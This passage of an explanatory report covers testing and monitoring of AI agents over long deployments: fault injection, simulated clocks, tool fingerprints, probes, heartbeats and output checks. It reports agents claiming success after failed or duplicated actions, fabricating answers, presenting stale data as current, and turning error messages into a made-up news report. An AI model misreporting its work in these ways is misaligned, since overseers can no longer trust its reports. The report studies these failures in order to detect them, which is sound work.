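The runs also have to be independent, and 299 repetitions of the same Tuesday are not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the office's agent behaves similarly, a tester who repeats an easy Tuesday will learn nothing about the Tuesdays the agent always gets wrong. Testing many different weeks is more informative than repeating one.

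### Why one comparison misleads

If a tester runs an agent once before a change and once after it, the two runs may differ even if the change had no effect. In Kraishan's experiments, pairs of fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three of the other models.

After a timeout, 59.6% of runs ended in the same state as a normal run. Normal runs also differ from one another, and most of the roughly 40% that didn't match would have differed without the timeout. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the share of matching runs, to 39.9%. A different final state isn't always wrong, since two correct runs might give the same meeting different titles.

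The remedy is to repeat each task many times before and after the change. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 runs before and 200 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. A vendor can afford that many runs, but an office manager probably can't.

### Estimating failures from changes

All 299 clean runs could take place on 1 October, with that day's tools, model and clock settings. They would support a prediction about day forty only if nothing relevant changed in between. An agent that saves the London time of the meeting would pass every run and then get the agenda wrong on 26 October.

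It helps to estimate the failures that changes cause separately from the agent's ordinary mistakes:

expected undetected failures = relevant changes in the period × chance the agent mishandles one × chance nobody notices

A relevant change is one that could affect the job, so a corrected spelling mistake in a tool's description usually wouldn't count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two relevant changes in forty days, the agent mishandles 40% of such changes, and nobody notices half of the resulting failures. The expected number of undetected failures is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they occur independently and at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Halving any of the three factors lowers that chance to about 18%.

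Multiplying averages can underestimate the risk of failure, because the changes that agents mishandle are often the ones people miss too. Suppose one of the two changes causes a visible error. The agent mishandles it with probability 0.1, and nobody notices with probability 0.2. The other change is silent, and its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the expected number of failures is 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.58. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.44, or about 57%, compared with 36% if both changes had the average probabilities.

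Testing before launch can't show how many changes the agent will face, because that depends on what other companies and people do. An owner has to estimate the number by watching the same tools for a while, or from measurements such as the 12% of MCP registry records that changed in a month. Tests are most useful for estimating the chance that the agent mishandles a change, but only for changes that someone has thought of. The chance that nobody notices a mishandled change depends on how closely people check the agent's work.

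Testers have several ways to estimate it. The table applies them to the office's Monday job.

| Method | What the tester does | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Cuts London's list of 26 events to twenty | Whether the agent notices the gap | Faults nobody thought to try |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Gives a new model the calendar responses from last autumn | Mistakes in weeks with known correct agendas | Changes to the services since then |
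| Sandbox copy | Lets the agent book meetings in an imitation calendar | Double bookings and unwanted edits | Differences between the copy and the real service |
| Simulated clock | Sets the date to 26 October, then 2 November | Mistakes when the clocks change | Changes that follow no schedule |
| Long trial run | Leaves the agent running for six weeks and checks every agenda | Real changes, and the effect of old notes | Changes that come after the trial |
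| Gradual release | Gives the agent a few users or limited powers at first | Problems that appear only in real use | Rare failures, and any that users don't report |

### Breaking one tool at a time

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a tool to see how the agent responds. Because agents vary so much from run to run, it works best when everything except the fault stays the same. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a program that does this for agents using MCP servers:

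1. The agent does a task with its real tools, and AgentCheck records every response.
2. The agent does the task again. AgentCheck replays the recorded responses but changes one of them, for instance by replacing a current figure with an old one.
3. If the agent now makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool. A tester should therefore use a test account, or the agent might send a real email.
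4. The developer adds a possible fix, and AgentCheck repeats the test with exactly the same fault.

The researchers wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault, and tried them on five combinations of model and harness. The best, using DeepSeek, passed 105 and the weakest, using Llama, passed 77. When they reran 36 of the scenarios with the same recorded tool responses, each had the same result as before. A pass-or-fail measure can hide variation that Kraishan's comparison of final states would show, but keeping the tool responses fixed probably also removed some of the variation.

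All five agents passed every scenario in which a tool's fields had changed. They did much worse with data that was old, contradictory, irrelevant or missing. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure instead of the latest one. Although the tool's response included the year, three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

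The repeated test can show which fixes work. With automatic retries, the Llama agent went from passing three of the ten timeout scenarios to all ten. When the tool returned old data, the agent passed only three or four of ten scenarios whichever fix the researchers tried, because the tool returns the same old value when called again.

By the same formula as before, a perfect score on ten scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what will happen in use. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and say readers should treat the findings as a hypothesis. They also introduced only one fault at a time, whereas an office could have an expired login and a clock change in the same week.

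*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents with a combination of repeated tasks, reworded requests and random tool faults, using simulated software for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Changing the requests did about as much damage as frequent tool faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added distractions or corrections. In a separate comparison, faults in roughly 15–20% of tool calls lowered success by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for one that reviewed its own failures.

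The simple agent completed all the scheduling tasks when nothing was broken, but each took only about two tool calls. Gupta's results provide little evidence about updates. Gupta lists changed schemas as a possible fault, but individually tested only timeouts, usage limits and partial responses. Gupta ran each combination of settings just twice, and both models were old by 2026.

### Freezing tools so that scores stay comparable

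Researchers who build benchmarks have often treated changing tools as a nuisance. ToolBench, released in 2023, tested models on more than 16,000 real online services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated some of its experiments months later for *StableToolBench*, and all four methods they tried scored lower than in the original paper. When they then called the services directly, only 44.4% of the calls worked. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because the researchers lacked permission.

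To make the scores repeatable, they put a program between the model and the services. It handles each call in this order:

1. If it has a saved response to the same call, it returns that.
2. If not, it tries the real service.
3. If the service doesn't work, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the documentation and up to five real examples.
4. The program saves the new response for next time.

StableToolBench answers tool calls with a program that started with about 165,000 saved responses. Keeping the tools the same is a sensible way to compare models fairly from one year to the next, but it removes the changes that an agent has to survive by day forty. An agent that scores well has shown that it can use a tool, but not that it can cope when the tool changes.

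Two later projects also tried to avoid unstable services. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaced the general-purpose model with ones trained to imitate more than 7,000 real services. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) used MCP tools instead and described the protocol as a "stable, unified interface". The protocol does give agents a stable way to call tools, but the tools themselves are not stable, as the decline in working Smithery servers showed a year later. In 2026, *MCPEvol-Bench* and *Δτ-Bench* instead changed the tools on purpose.

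Saved responses are also useful when a vendor is about to retire a model. The agent's owner can replay the past six Mondays with the replacement and compare its agendas with ones that somebody has checked. This tests the new model under known conditions, but it works poorly if the new model makes different calls from the old one, because the recording won't contain responses to those calls.

### Copies of real services

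A sandbox copy of a service can answer calls that nobody recorded. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) imitates Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project-management service Linear. Every run starts with the same messages, files and events. After the run, Agent-Diff compares the service's database with its state before the run to check whether the agent made the right changes.

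An agent scores zero on a task if it changes something it shouldn't, even if it does everything the user asked. An agent that booked the joint meeting twice would therefore score zero here, though it could have passed Δτ-Bench. Nine models attempted 224 tasks, 60 of them in the calendar. Without documentation, the best model scored 88.1 out of 100 and the worst scored 38.0.

The tests also included a natural experiment on unfamiliar tools. In July 2025, Box introduced functions for organizing files into shared "hubs", too late for most of the models to have learned about them in training. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 on tasks involving hubs and 73.1 on other Box tasks. Documentation raised the average by 19.0 points on hub tasks but only 3.4 on the others. In one hub task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an unrelated older function, got empty responses, and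 reported success. With documentation, it completed the task correctly.

This is encouraging for agents that get current descriptions of their tools at the start of each run. It also suggests that tests built on well-known services overestimate how well an agent will do when a service changes, because the model may be relying partly on memorized information.

The copies are still limited. Pysklo and colleagues checked them against the real services, but aimed to imitate only the functions their tasks use. They left out background effects such as notifications, which didn't matter for those tasks. But for an agent that relies on calendar notifications, an expired registration could be the most important fault in a month-long run. The copy also won't reflect changes Google makes to its calendar until someone updates it.

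### Moving the clock forward

The clock changes are easy to test in advance. On 1 October, the manager could have asked the agent to schedule the meetings for 27 October and 3 November in a test calendar.

Testing other scheduled changes requires a simulated clock that makes weeks pass quickly, and the tester has to control it for both the agent and everything the agent uses. If only the agent's clock moves to November, the real calendar service will still be running on October's date, so a notification registration that should have expired will still work.

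*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated several weeks this way with recorded news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. Agents had jobs such as sending a daily digest or warning of news before a price moved. The clock advanced only while an agent was waiting, and the agent could see only what was public at that simulated time. The researchers tested eight models and three ways of waking them: the agent chose how long to sleep, wrote a program to watch for events, or ran on a schedule that it could edit.

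A one-week trial would have missed some agents' problems because they began later. One agent, running on Claude Haiku, sent its daily digest normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day, although its instructions hadn't changed. A one-week trial would have caught the problems of other agents, which made a poor choice at the start and kept to it. One that predicted which Reddit posts would become popular woke only every twelve hours and scored 5.5, while runs of the same model that woke every six hours scored 38.

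A fixed schedule prevented some of these failures. On two jobs that required a web browser, agents that chose when to sleep sometimes skipped whole days, and scheduled agents did much better. But one scheduled agent decided to wait before sending notifications and missed them, while another woke every time and did nothing. On forecasting, the scheduled agents did worse than the others because they woke most often and kept pushing their forecasts toward certainty.

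For every job, scores varied more between repeated runs of the same model with the same way of waking than between models or between ways of waking. This is partly because a bad habit can affect a whole run. The 960 times an hourly agent wakes in forty days are therefore not independent for another reason, which is that the same bad habit may affect all of them.

Some tests use scripted events instead of recorded ones. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues built ten imitation websites for *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, including an email client and a calendar, where messages arrive and prices move at set times. The agent has to wait for an event and then respond, for example by telling the user when a post reaches 100 likes. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

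Some agents had trouble waiting. With a simple sleep function, GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the tasks in which no event occurred, because it often gave up early. With a function that checked the page every second and called the model only when something new appeared, it passed 75% of all tasks. On tasks stretched from ten minutes to forty, it passed 69% at a median cost of $0.48 per task, compared with $4.65 with the sleep function. The benchmark shows whether an agent can wait, but even the longer tasks last less than a thousandth of forty days, so it can't show whether the agent will still be working in six weeks.

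### A long task is different from a long deployment

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do without help. It measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models. This doesn't show that an agent can run for 27 hours before something goes wrong, or that forty days (960 hours) isn't far off if progress continues.

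METR's time horizon measures task difficulty. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

A long task in this sense is one that is hard to split into separate parts, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, if the Monday job would take the manager half an hour, forty days of it is a half-hour task done six times.

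A horizon of 27 hours therefore suggests that the model is capable of the work, but doesn't show whether it would do it reliably or adapt when circumstances change. The figure is for a 50% success rate, and no office would accept an agenda that is wrong every other week. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so they don't test what happens when someone else's calendar changes three weeks after the agent was set up.

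*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that success fell geometrically with the number of steps in tests of nine models on tasks of five lengths. If each step succeeds with probability s, a task of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. The number of steps mattered more than the amount of text the model had to read. This suggests that a ten-step run on day forty should go as well as one on day one, provided that the tools and the agent's notes are still good. An agent that treats six weeks of work as one continuous task would become less likely to succeed as the steps accumulated.

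### Trials that last for weeks

The most direct test is to leave an agent running and observe it. *Emergence World* (2026) reports a 15-day trial with groups of agents in five simulated worlds. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had access to live weather reports, news and the internet, so their information changed every day. Because only the model differed between worlds, the trial could show how different models behave over two weeks. It could not show how much harm a changed tool does, since that would require a second set of worlds where the tool stayed the same.

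Simulations can cover longer periods. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier project, FutureSim, that replays 90 days of news while agents revise their forecasts once a day. As in ReLiveGym, it is mainly the news that changes. ReLiveGym kept the agent software for the browser jobs at a fixed version, which makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out software updates, which are among the most likely changes in an office.

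Other researchers measure how agents change over sessions instead of days. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran 400 tests of 50 to 200 sessions each, with six models and ten memory systems. Some agents lost a value from memory but still gave well-formed replies, which hid the loss. Information that agents had derived from earlier facts, such as a running total, became unreliable as updates accumulated. The same wrong answer could also have different causes that needed different repairs. An agent that runs hourly completes 200 sessions in just over eight days, while one that runs weekly takes almost four years. A test like this can therefore reveal memory problems long before the office's agent would have them, but it doesn't show what other companies will change in the meantime.

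A real six-week trial would include those changes, but only the ones that happened to occur during it. If an office averages two relevant changes every forty days, and they come at random, a forty-day trial has about a 14% chance of containing none. The results might also be out of date soon after the trial finished, as they would have been for the short-lived Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### The same change for agents with different histories

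An agent's notes can affect how well it copes with a change, so a test should include agents with and without them. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* proposes preparing several copies of an agent with different memories and saved procedures, making the same change to a tool or policy for all of them, and comparing their work before and after.

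The researchers describe an assistant that writes reports using a statistics service. One copy belongs to a new user and has no saved procedures. The other belongs to an experienced user and has notes about the old version of the service, a procedure for writing reports, and an old rule about keeping personal data. The service then starts requiring a new parameter, and the company tightens its data policy. The first copy may fail once and recover. The second may fix its call to the service but keep following the old data rule, or break a different report that relies on the same procedure.

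They suggest measuring several things for each copy:

- How many relevant tasks it takes before the agent works correctly again.
- Whether it admits uncertainty and proposes a next step when it can't finish.
- Whether it still follows safety and privacy rules.
- Whether unrelated work stays as good as before.
- What share of the tasks it used to do correctly now fail.

In the office example, the tester could run two copies of the agent, give only one the note that a single call gets every event, and then limit each call to twenty events. If only the copy with the note double-books the meeting, the note is the likely cause. How many tasks the agent takes to recover would matter a lot here, because an agent that runs only on Mondays and needs three attempts would take three weeks.

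This is still a proposal. The researchers examined 15 public benchmarks and found none that made a fixed change, kept the agent's memory across it, measured the effects on the agent's other work, and compared users with different histories. MCPEvol-Bench changed the tools but started its agents afresh, while AgingBench, by Zhu, Ro and colleagues, ages its agents. An office's agent has to deal with changing tools and its own aging at the same time.

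### Releasing an agent gradually

An owner can find out what testing leaves uncertain by using the agent while the possible harm is still small. The manager could have had the agent prepare drafts for the first five Mondays and compared each one with both calendars before sending it. This would have been slow, but it would have covered both clock changes. If the manager had let the agent send its own emails after three good drafts, the checks would have ended just before the first mistake.

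A vendor can learn faster because it has many users. Suppose it has 10,000 agents that run every Monday and gives a new version to 5% of them. If all 500 run correctly the first Monday, the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. But the vendor usually learns of failures only from users' complaints. If users report one failure in ten, a week without complaints shows only that the rate is below about 6%. The 500 also have to include users with different jobs, for the same reason that a tester should try different Tuesdays.

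The vendor can't release the calendar company's changes gradually, but the agents still on the old version can help identify them. If only the agents with the new version get worse, the update is probably the cause. If both groups get worse in the same week, the vendor should look first at the services they share.

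## How silent failures are caught in use

Nothing reports a silent failure, so it lasts until someone or something checks the work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one system, a personal assistant built on OpenClaw that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but they raised no alarm during most of the failures. In about 70% of cases, a person found the problem by reading what the assistant had sent.

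That share may be unusually high, because this operator read the output closely and Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed. The durations may be too short, since the data exclude failures that nobody had found by the end of the study.

### Runs that never happen

The standard protection against a missed run is a heartbeat, a signal that a scheduled job sends each time it runs. With WegC Healthchecks, a monitoring service at the University of Graz, the job sends the signal by contacting a web address, and the service notifies the owner if it doesn't arrive when expected. This catches failures that the job can't report itself, such as a power loss or a stopped scheduler.

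In late 2026, one computer ran four scheduled agents, with a combined 24 runs a day. On 24 October, the model provider for three of them began rejecting every request because the account had reached its usage cap. By 2 November, 182 runs had failed and none had succeeded. The computer had no failure monitoring, so there was no alert, and nobody noticed that the agents' usual email reports had stopped. An agent discovered the outage in the scheduler's records during the first run that worked again.

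The scheduler had started every run on time, so a heartbeat sent at the start of each run would have kept arriving for all nine days, while one sent at the end would have stopped with the first failure. The computer now has a script that reads the records every hour and emails the operator after three failures within three hours. On the October records, it would have sent an email about four hours after the first failure. But the script runs on the same scheduler as the agents, so reporting that the whole computer is down requires an outside heartbeat service.

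Checkly, which sells monitoring software, advises sending the signal only when a task succeeds. One of its example scripts checks whether the program ended with an error, but an agent can end normally after doing nothing. The check shouldn't rely on the model's own report either, because agents in Li's simulation usually reported success even after duplicating an action.

For the Monday job, a small separate program could look for Tuesday's meeting in the calendar and one copy of the agenda in the sent folder, and send the heartbeat only if it finds both. If no heartbeat arrives by 9:30 in New York, the service emails the manager, who still has a day to send the agenda by hand. The deadline needs a named time zone too. If the manager enters it as 13:30 UTC, it will work throughout October but cause a false alarm on 2 November, when the run doesn't start until 14:00 UTC.

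Heartbeats are harder to use for an agent that waits for events, because a week without signals may only mean that no events occurred. The owner can create events on purpose, for instance with a program that moves an appointment in a test calendar every day, and expect a signal each time. This tests most of the path from the calendar's notification to the end of the run, but it wouldn't reveal an expired registration for a different calendar.

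Owners of commercial agents may have a simpler tool. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a new view of what a dot is working on and what it is watching in the background. Engadget reports that the view also lists finished work and lets the owner stop tasks. The manager could notice there that Monday's agenda is missing, but only by opening the app and remembering what should be there. An agenda with the wrong time would presumably appear as finished work.

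### Comparing a tool's definition with a saved copy

An owner can detect interface changes by saving a fingerprint of each tool, a short code that a program calculates from the tool's name, description and schema. Changing even one letter produces a different code. The agent's software recalculates the code at the start of every run and, if it has changed, blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the new definition. The owner or vendor has to save the original because the MCP registry doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan also recommends recording the server's web host and a fingerprint of its software package, to detect a move to a new host.

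A fingerprint reveals changes only in the text it covers. Ameur and colleagues tested a version of mcp-scan, a security scanner, that computed its fingerprint from a tool's description alone. When they added a parameter for sending data to a web address and left the description unchanged, the scanner gave no warning.

Fingerprinting a tool's whole definition causes more alarms than fingerprinting only its schema. In Ameur and colleagues' comparison of releases, whole-definition fingerprints would have raised 2,004 questions about existing tools, compared with 1,197 for schema fingerprints. The official example servers would have caused few of these questions, so an owner who uses stable servers can realistically check every change.

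Some changes in behavior also change a tool's definition. One version of the Azure MCP Server, which Kim and Kang also examined, enabled public network access if a call didn't mention it. The next version added a parameter for this setting and turned access off by default, so the tool's fingerprint would have changed. Comparing fingerprints can't detect a change like the one in DBHub, which left the interface the same.

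### Asking a question with a known answer

To detect a change behind an identical interface, someone has to call the tool. A probe is a test call with a known correct answer. ProbeID, the program that Chen and colleagues used in their eleven-week census, works as follows:

1. While the tool is trusted, the program generates up to 512 valid test calls from its schema and saves the answers.
2. It removes details that are expected to change, such as timestamps.
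3. Later, it repeats a random selection of the calls and gives each new answer a distance from the saved one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.
4. It averages the distances and blocks the tool if the average exceeds a limit.

The limit allows for the tool's normal variation, s, and for chance in the selection of m test calls. At an error rate of 5%, it is:

limit = s + √(ln 40 / 2m)

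The second term is 0.48 for 8 calls, 0.24 for 32 and 0.06 for 512. With one call it is 1.36, which exceeds the largest possible distance, so the program can never block the tool. Changing one field in a long answer may produce an average distance of only 0.1, which is too small to detect with 32 calls. Counting any difference as 1 makes such a change much easier to detect, but this exact comparison works less well for tools whose answers naturally vary.

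To test the method, Chen and colleagues replaced four servers, used for jobs such as unit conversion and medical calculations, with imitations that kept the same tool names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. An agent then attempted 16 tasks.

| Check on the tools | Wrong results given to the agent | Tasks affected | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Average distance, up to 512 calls per check | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
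| Exact comparison, up to 32 calls per check | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

Neither check blocked any tool on the genuine servers. The benchmark's own task-success score was perfect with and without the wrong values, so it would not have revealed the problem.

All the wrong results that got past the checks came from two tools. One did calculations on named tables of numbers, but the test calls used invented names, so the genuine server and the imitation both replied that no such table existed. The other tool converted several units at once. The program could generate only seven different test calls for it, and none used a conversion that had changed, so repeating them would never have found the fault.

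A limit of twenty events in "list events" would be easy to miss in the same way, because most randomly chosen days have fewer. The office could instead keep a test calendar with 26 invented events on one day and check every Monday that the tool returns all 26. This would catch the limit even if it had existed from the start, because the tester knows the right number, whereas ProbeID would have saved the short list as the correct answer.

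Test calls to "create event" should also use a test calendar, since each one adds a real event, and the calendar has to be reset before the next test. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a counter gave a different answer on every call, so ProbeID couldn't recognize even the genuine tool until they restarted the counter for each test.

A failed probe shows that a tool has changed, but not that the change is bad. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the new behavior and save new answers.

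### Comparing the work with a second source

The tools can all work while the agent uses them badly, as when it copies an old London time from its notes. For the Monday job, a program could check the result after the agent books the meeting and before it sends the agenda:

- The calendar contains exactly one joint meeting on Tuesday, at 10:00 in New York.
- The London time in the agenda matches the time in the London calendar.
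- The guests are the eight people on the office's current list.
- None of them has another event at that time.
- Every item in the shared document is in the agenda.

On 26 October, the program would find 15:00 in the agenda and 14:00 in the calendar.

The second source must not share the first one's fault. If the program also requests all of London's events and gets only the first twenty, it will confirm the agent's mistake. Requesting only events during the meeting hour would avoid the limit, because it should return just a few, including any clashing client call.

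Checking before the email goes out also prevents the harm instead of just reporting it. Mittal found that agents' first errors tended to come early in a task and that their accuracy did not recover afterwards. Mittal therefore recommends checking individual steps wherever they are easy to test, because a monitor that checks only the final outcome detects a failure after it has happened.

### Checking an answer against what the tools returned

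When there is no second source, a program can still compare an agent's answer with the agent's own tool results. Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor for RetryRealistic, the test environment where they had measured how often agents fabricate answers. An early version used a model to judge whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones, because the model couldn't verify the facts involved.

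The final version uses ordinary code for most of this work:

1. It extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. For a total, average or count, it repeats the calculation from the data, so that it doesn't reject a correct total just because no tool returned that number.
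4. Only then does a model check whether the agent answered a different question.

An agent whose answer is rejected can revise it once. If an error occurs during the run, the Monitor also uses a model stronger than any of the agents to give advice. With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With the Monitor but without the model's check in step 4, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that check.

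The Monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of those 324 runs, because it starts after an error and a partial result doesn't cause one. A total calculated from half the sales also agrees with everything the agent received. The first check might miss the wrong London time too, since "15:00" may well appear elsewhere in London's calendar.

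*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared checks that recalculate totals and confirm that the agent made every necessary call with a statistical monitor that learns what an agent's healthy runs look like and flags anything unusual. The checks caught 96% of the failed runs and raised no false alarms in 63 correct ones. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm. Dubey's tasks suited the checks because they had totals to recalculate and known lists of necessary calls. The checks would still miss a plausible but wrong number from a tool.

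The statistical monitor may also stop working when the agent's model changes. When Dubey trained it on runs of one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. If a vendor replaced the model in week three of a deployment, the owner would have to collect new healthy runs and retrain the monitor.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught 55% of the failures Dubey studied and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 runs in which the agent had strayed from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. A model might therefore flag an agenda for the wrong project but miss one with the wrong time.

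### What people notice

People can catch problems that nobody thought to write a check for. In one of Wu's cases, a formatting fault put error messages where a summarizing job expected news. The model turned them into a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the assistant sent it as a normal update.

Wu also reviewed whether the assistant's governance checks, a set of automated rules, could have prevented the first 15 failures. The rules in place at the time would not have fully prevented any of them, while those added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again. Such checks mainly protect an owner from failures that someone has already seen. Wu therefore set aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed.

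Reading only a sample saves time but delays detection. If a manager reviews a random share r of the runs, a lasting fault will affect an average of 1/r runs by the time the manager sees one of them. A manager who reviews a quarter of the weekly agendas will therefore see the fault after an average of four bad ones. For an agent that runs hourly, reviewing one run in a hundred allows an average of about four days of bad work. Both figures assume the manager recognizes the fault on sight. With only one agenda a week, reading them all is the better choice.

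### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 5 runs in 1,000 are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 runs, it will flag on average 4.5 bad runs and about 50 good ones (5% of 995), so only about 8% of the flagged runs will be bad.

In general, if p is the share of bad runs, c the share of them that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

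Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps, because only 9% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every bad run. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share of real alarms to 47%. Finding no false alarms in a small test doesn't rule out the problem, since zero in 63 runs is compatible with an actual rate of up to 4.6%.

A second check on the flagged runs also reduces false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about four real alarms and 2.5 false ones will remain, so 62% of the alarms will be real. However, the two checks will both flag only 81% of the bad runs. If both rely on the same calendar plugin, their mistakes won't be independent and the gain will be smaller.

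The burden of false alarms depends on how often the agent runs. If 5% of runs raise a false alarm, a weekly agent will send its owner two or three a year. An hourly one will send about 48 in forty days, and the owner will probably stop reading the messages. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

### What monitoring costs

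If each alarm in the example takes ten minutes to investigate, 54 alarms take nine hours, or two hours for every bad run found. Monitoring can also require a lot of computation. Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run to supervise agents step by step, in runs of about 11 steps.

Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced this kind of cost for software that screens its models' output. Full screening added 23% to the cost of running the models. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by giving everything a light check and using the expensive analysis only on whatever looked risky. An office could similarly use code to check every agenda and call a model or a person only when something doesn't match.

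Logging everything is also expensive for a busy company. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that would have to store every model call, reasoning step and tool call for thousands of new clients, with the records spread across several companies. Logs of the office's six Monday runs would take up little space, and a durable execution platform would keep most of the information anyway. The main risk would be to privacy, since the logs would contain both offices' calendars. The manager should decide who can read them and when to delete them.

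Spending more on detection can still be worthwhile. Wu found that silent failures took roughly ten to a hundred times longer to find than to fix.

### Monitors that stop working

A broken monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report. In Wu's system, 67 checks passed for months because the software read their instructions from the wrong field and ran an empty command. A program that monitored other jobs was itself unmonitored, and it stopped for seven days.

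During a nine-hour outage, three alarms failed for different reasons. A rule against messages at night blocked the first, the second wrote a warning to a log without notifying anyone, and the third reported a successful restart without checking that the service was working. In another case, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that OpenClaw reserves for instructions. The file's contents led the model to answer every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removes this code before sending a reply, so the user got no answers for 13 hours.

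Wu recommends testing each alarm by causing the fault it should detect. Wu's team found the 67 empty checks after breaking something on purpose and seeing that a new check didn't react. The office manager could cancel one test run and see whether the missing heartbeat produces an email. A warning also needs a route that the failure can't block, so an alarm about the mail service should go by text message.

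### What to do when an alarm sounds

An owner can pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Pausing the agent prevents more mistakes, but someone then has to do its work, such as writing Monday's agenda. Disconnecting the calendar doesn't fully fix the problem either, because the dot keeps any calendar information it has already saved, as Search Engine Journal reports.

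Read-only mode is often a better first step. The agent can still read the calendars and prepare a draft, but can't book meetings or send email. Dots already have similar limits when they do research without a request, and a Custom Rule could block the same actions during assigned work. If only one tool has changed, the software can block just that tool. Ameur and colleagues' prototype does this by hiding the tool from the model and refusing any calls to it.

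Retrying may fix a failure if the agent made the mistake and the tools are sound. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered information. Trying again with no added information fixed 16%. Telling the model which check had failed fixed 45%. Also telling it what the check had found, which sometimes included the correct answer, did no better. Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%. But if a tool keeps returning bad data, each retry will receive the same data, so the agent should stop and ask a person.

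The manager has to undo some of the agent's work. They can delete a wrongly booked meeting, but they can only follow up a mistaken email with a correction. If the calendar's limit began on 15 October and the alarm came on 9 November, the manager needs to check four agendas and any notes the agent saved between those dates. Before reversing a calendar change, the manager should make sure that nobody has edited the event since.

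An alert should include enough evidence for a quick decision. "The agenda has 15:00 in London, but the calendar has 14:00" is much more useful than a warning that a run was unusual. One of Wu's jobs failed for two days with only a general server error. The original reply had included the cause, a used-up usage quota, but three programs had passed the error along and removed the explanation.

Alerts should also stay out of the agent's conversation. One alert was still in the chat history of Wu's assistant when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later. The model treated the alert as an unfinished task and told the user to change the computer's security settings.

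### A plan for the Monday meeting

A few small programs and regular checks of the results would catch most of the failures in this example. The office doesn't need a large monitoring system for one agenda a week.

| When | What to check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the agent starts | Tool fingerprints match, and the test calendar returns all 26 events | Let the agent prepare a draft but not book or send anything |
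| After booking, before the email | One meeting, the right time in both cities, the right guests and no clashes | Hold the agenda and show the manager the mismatch |
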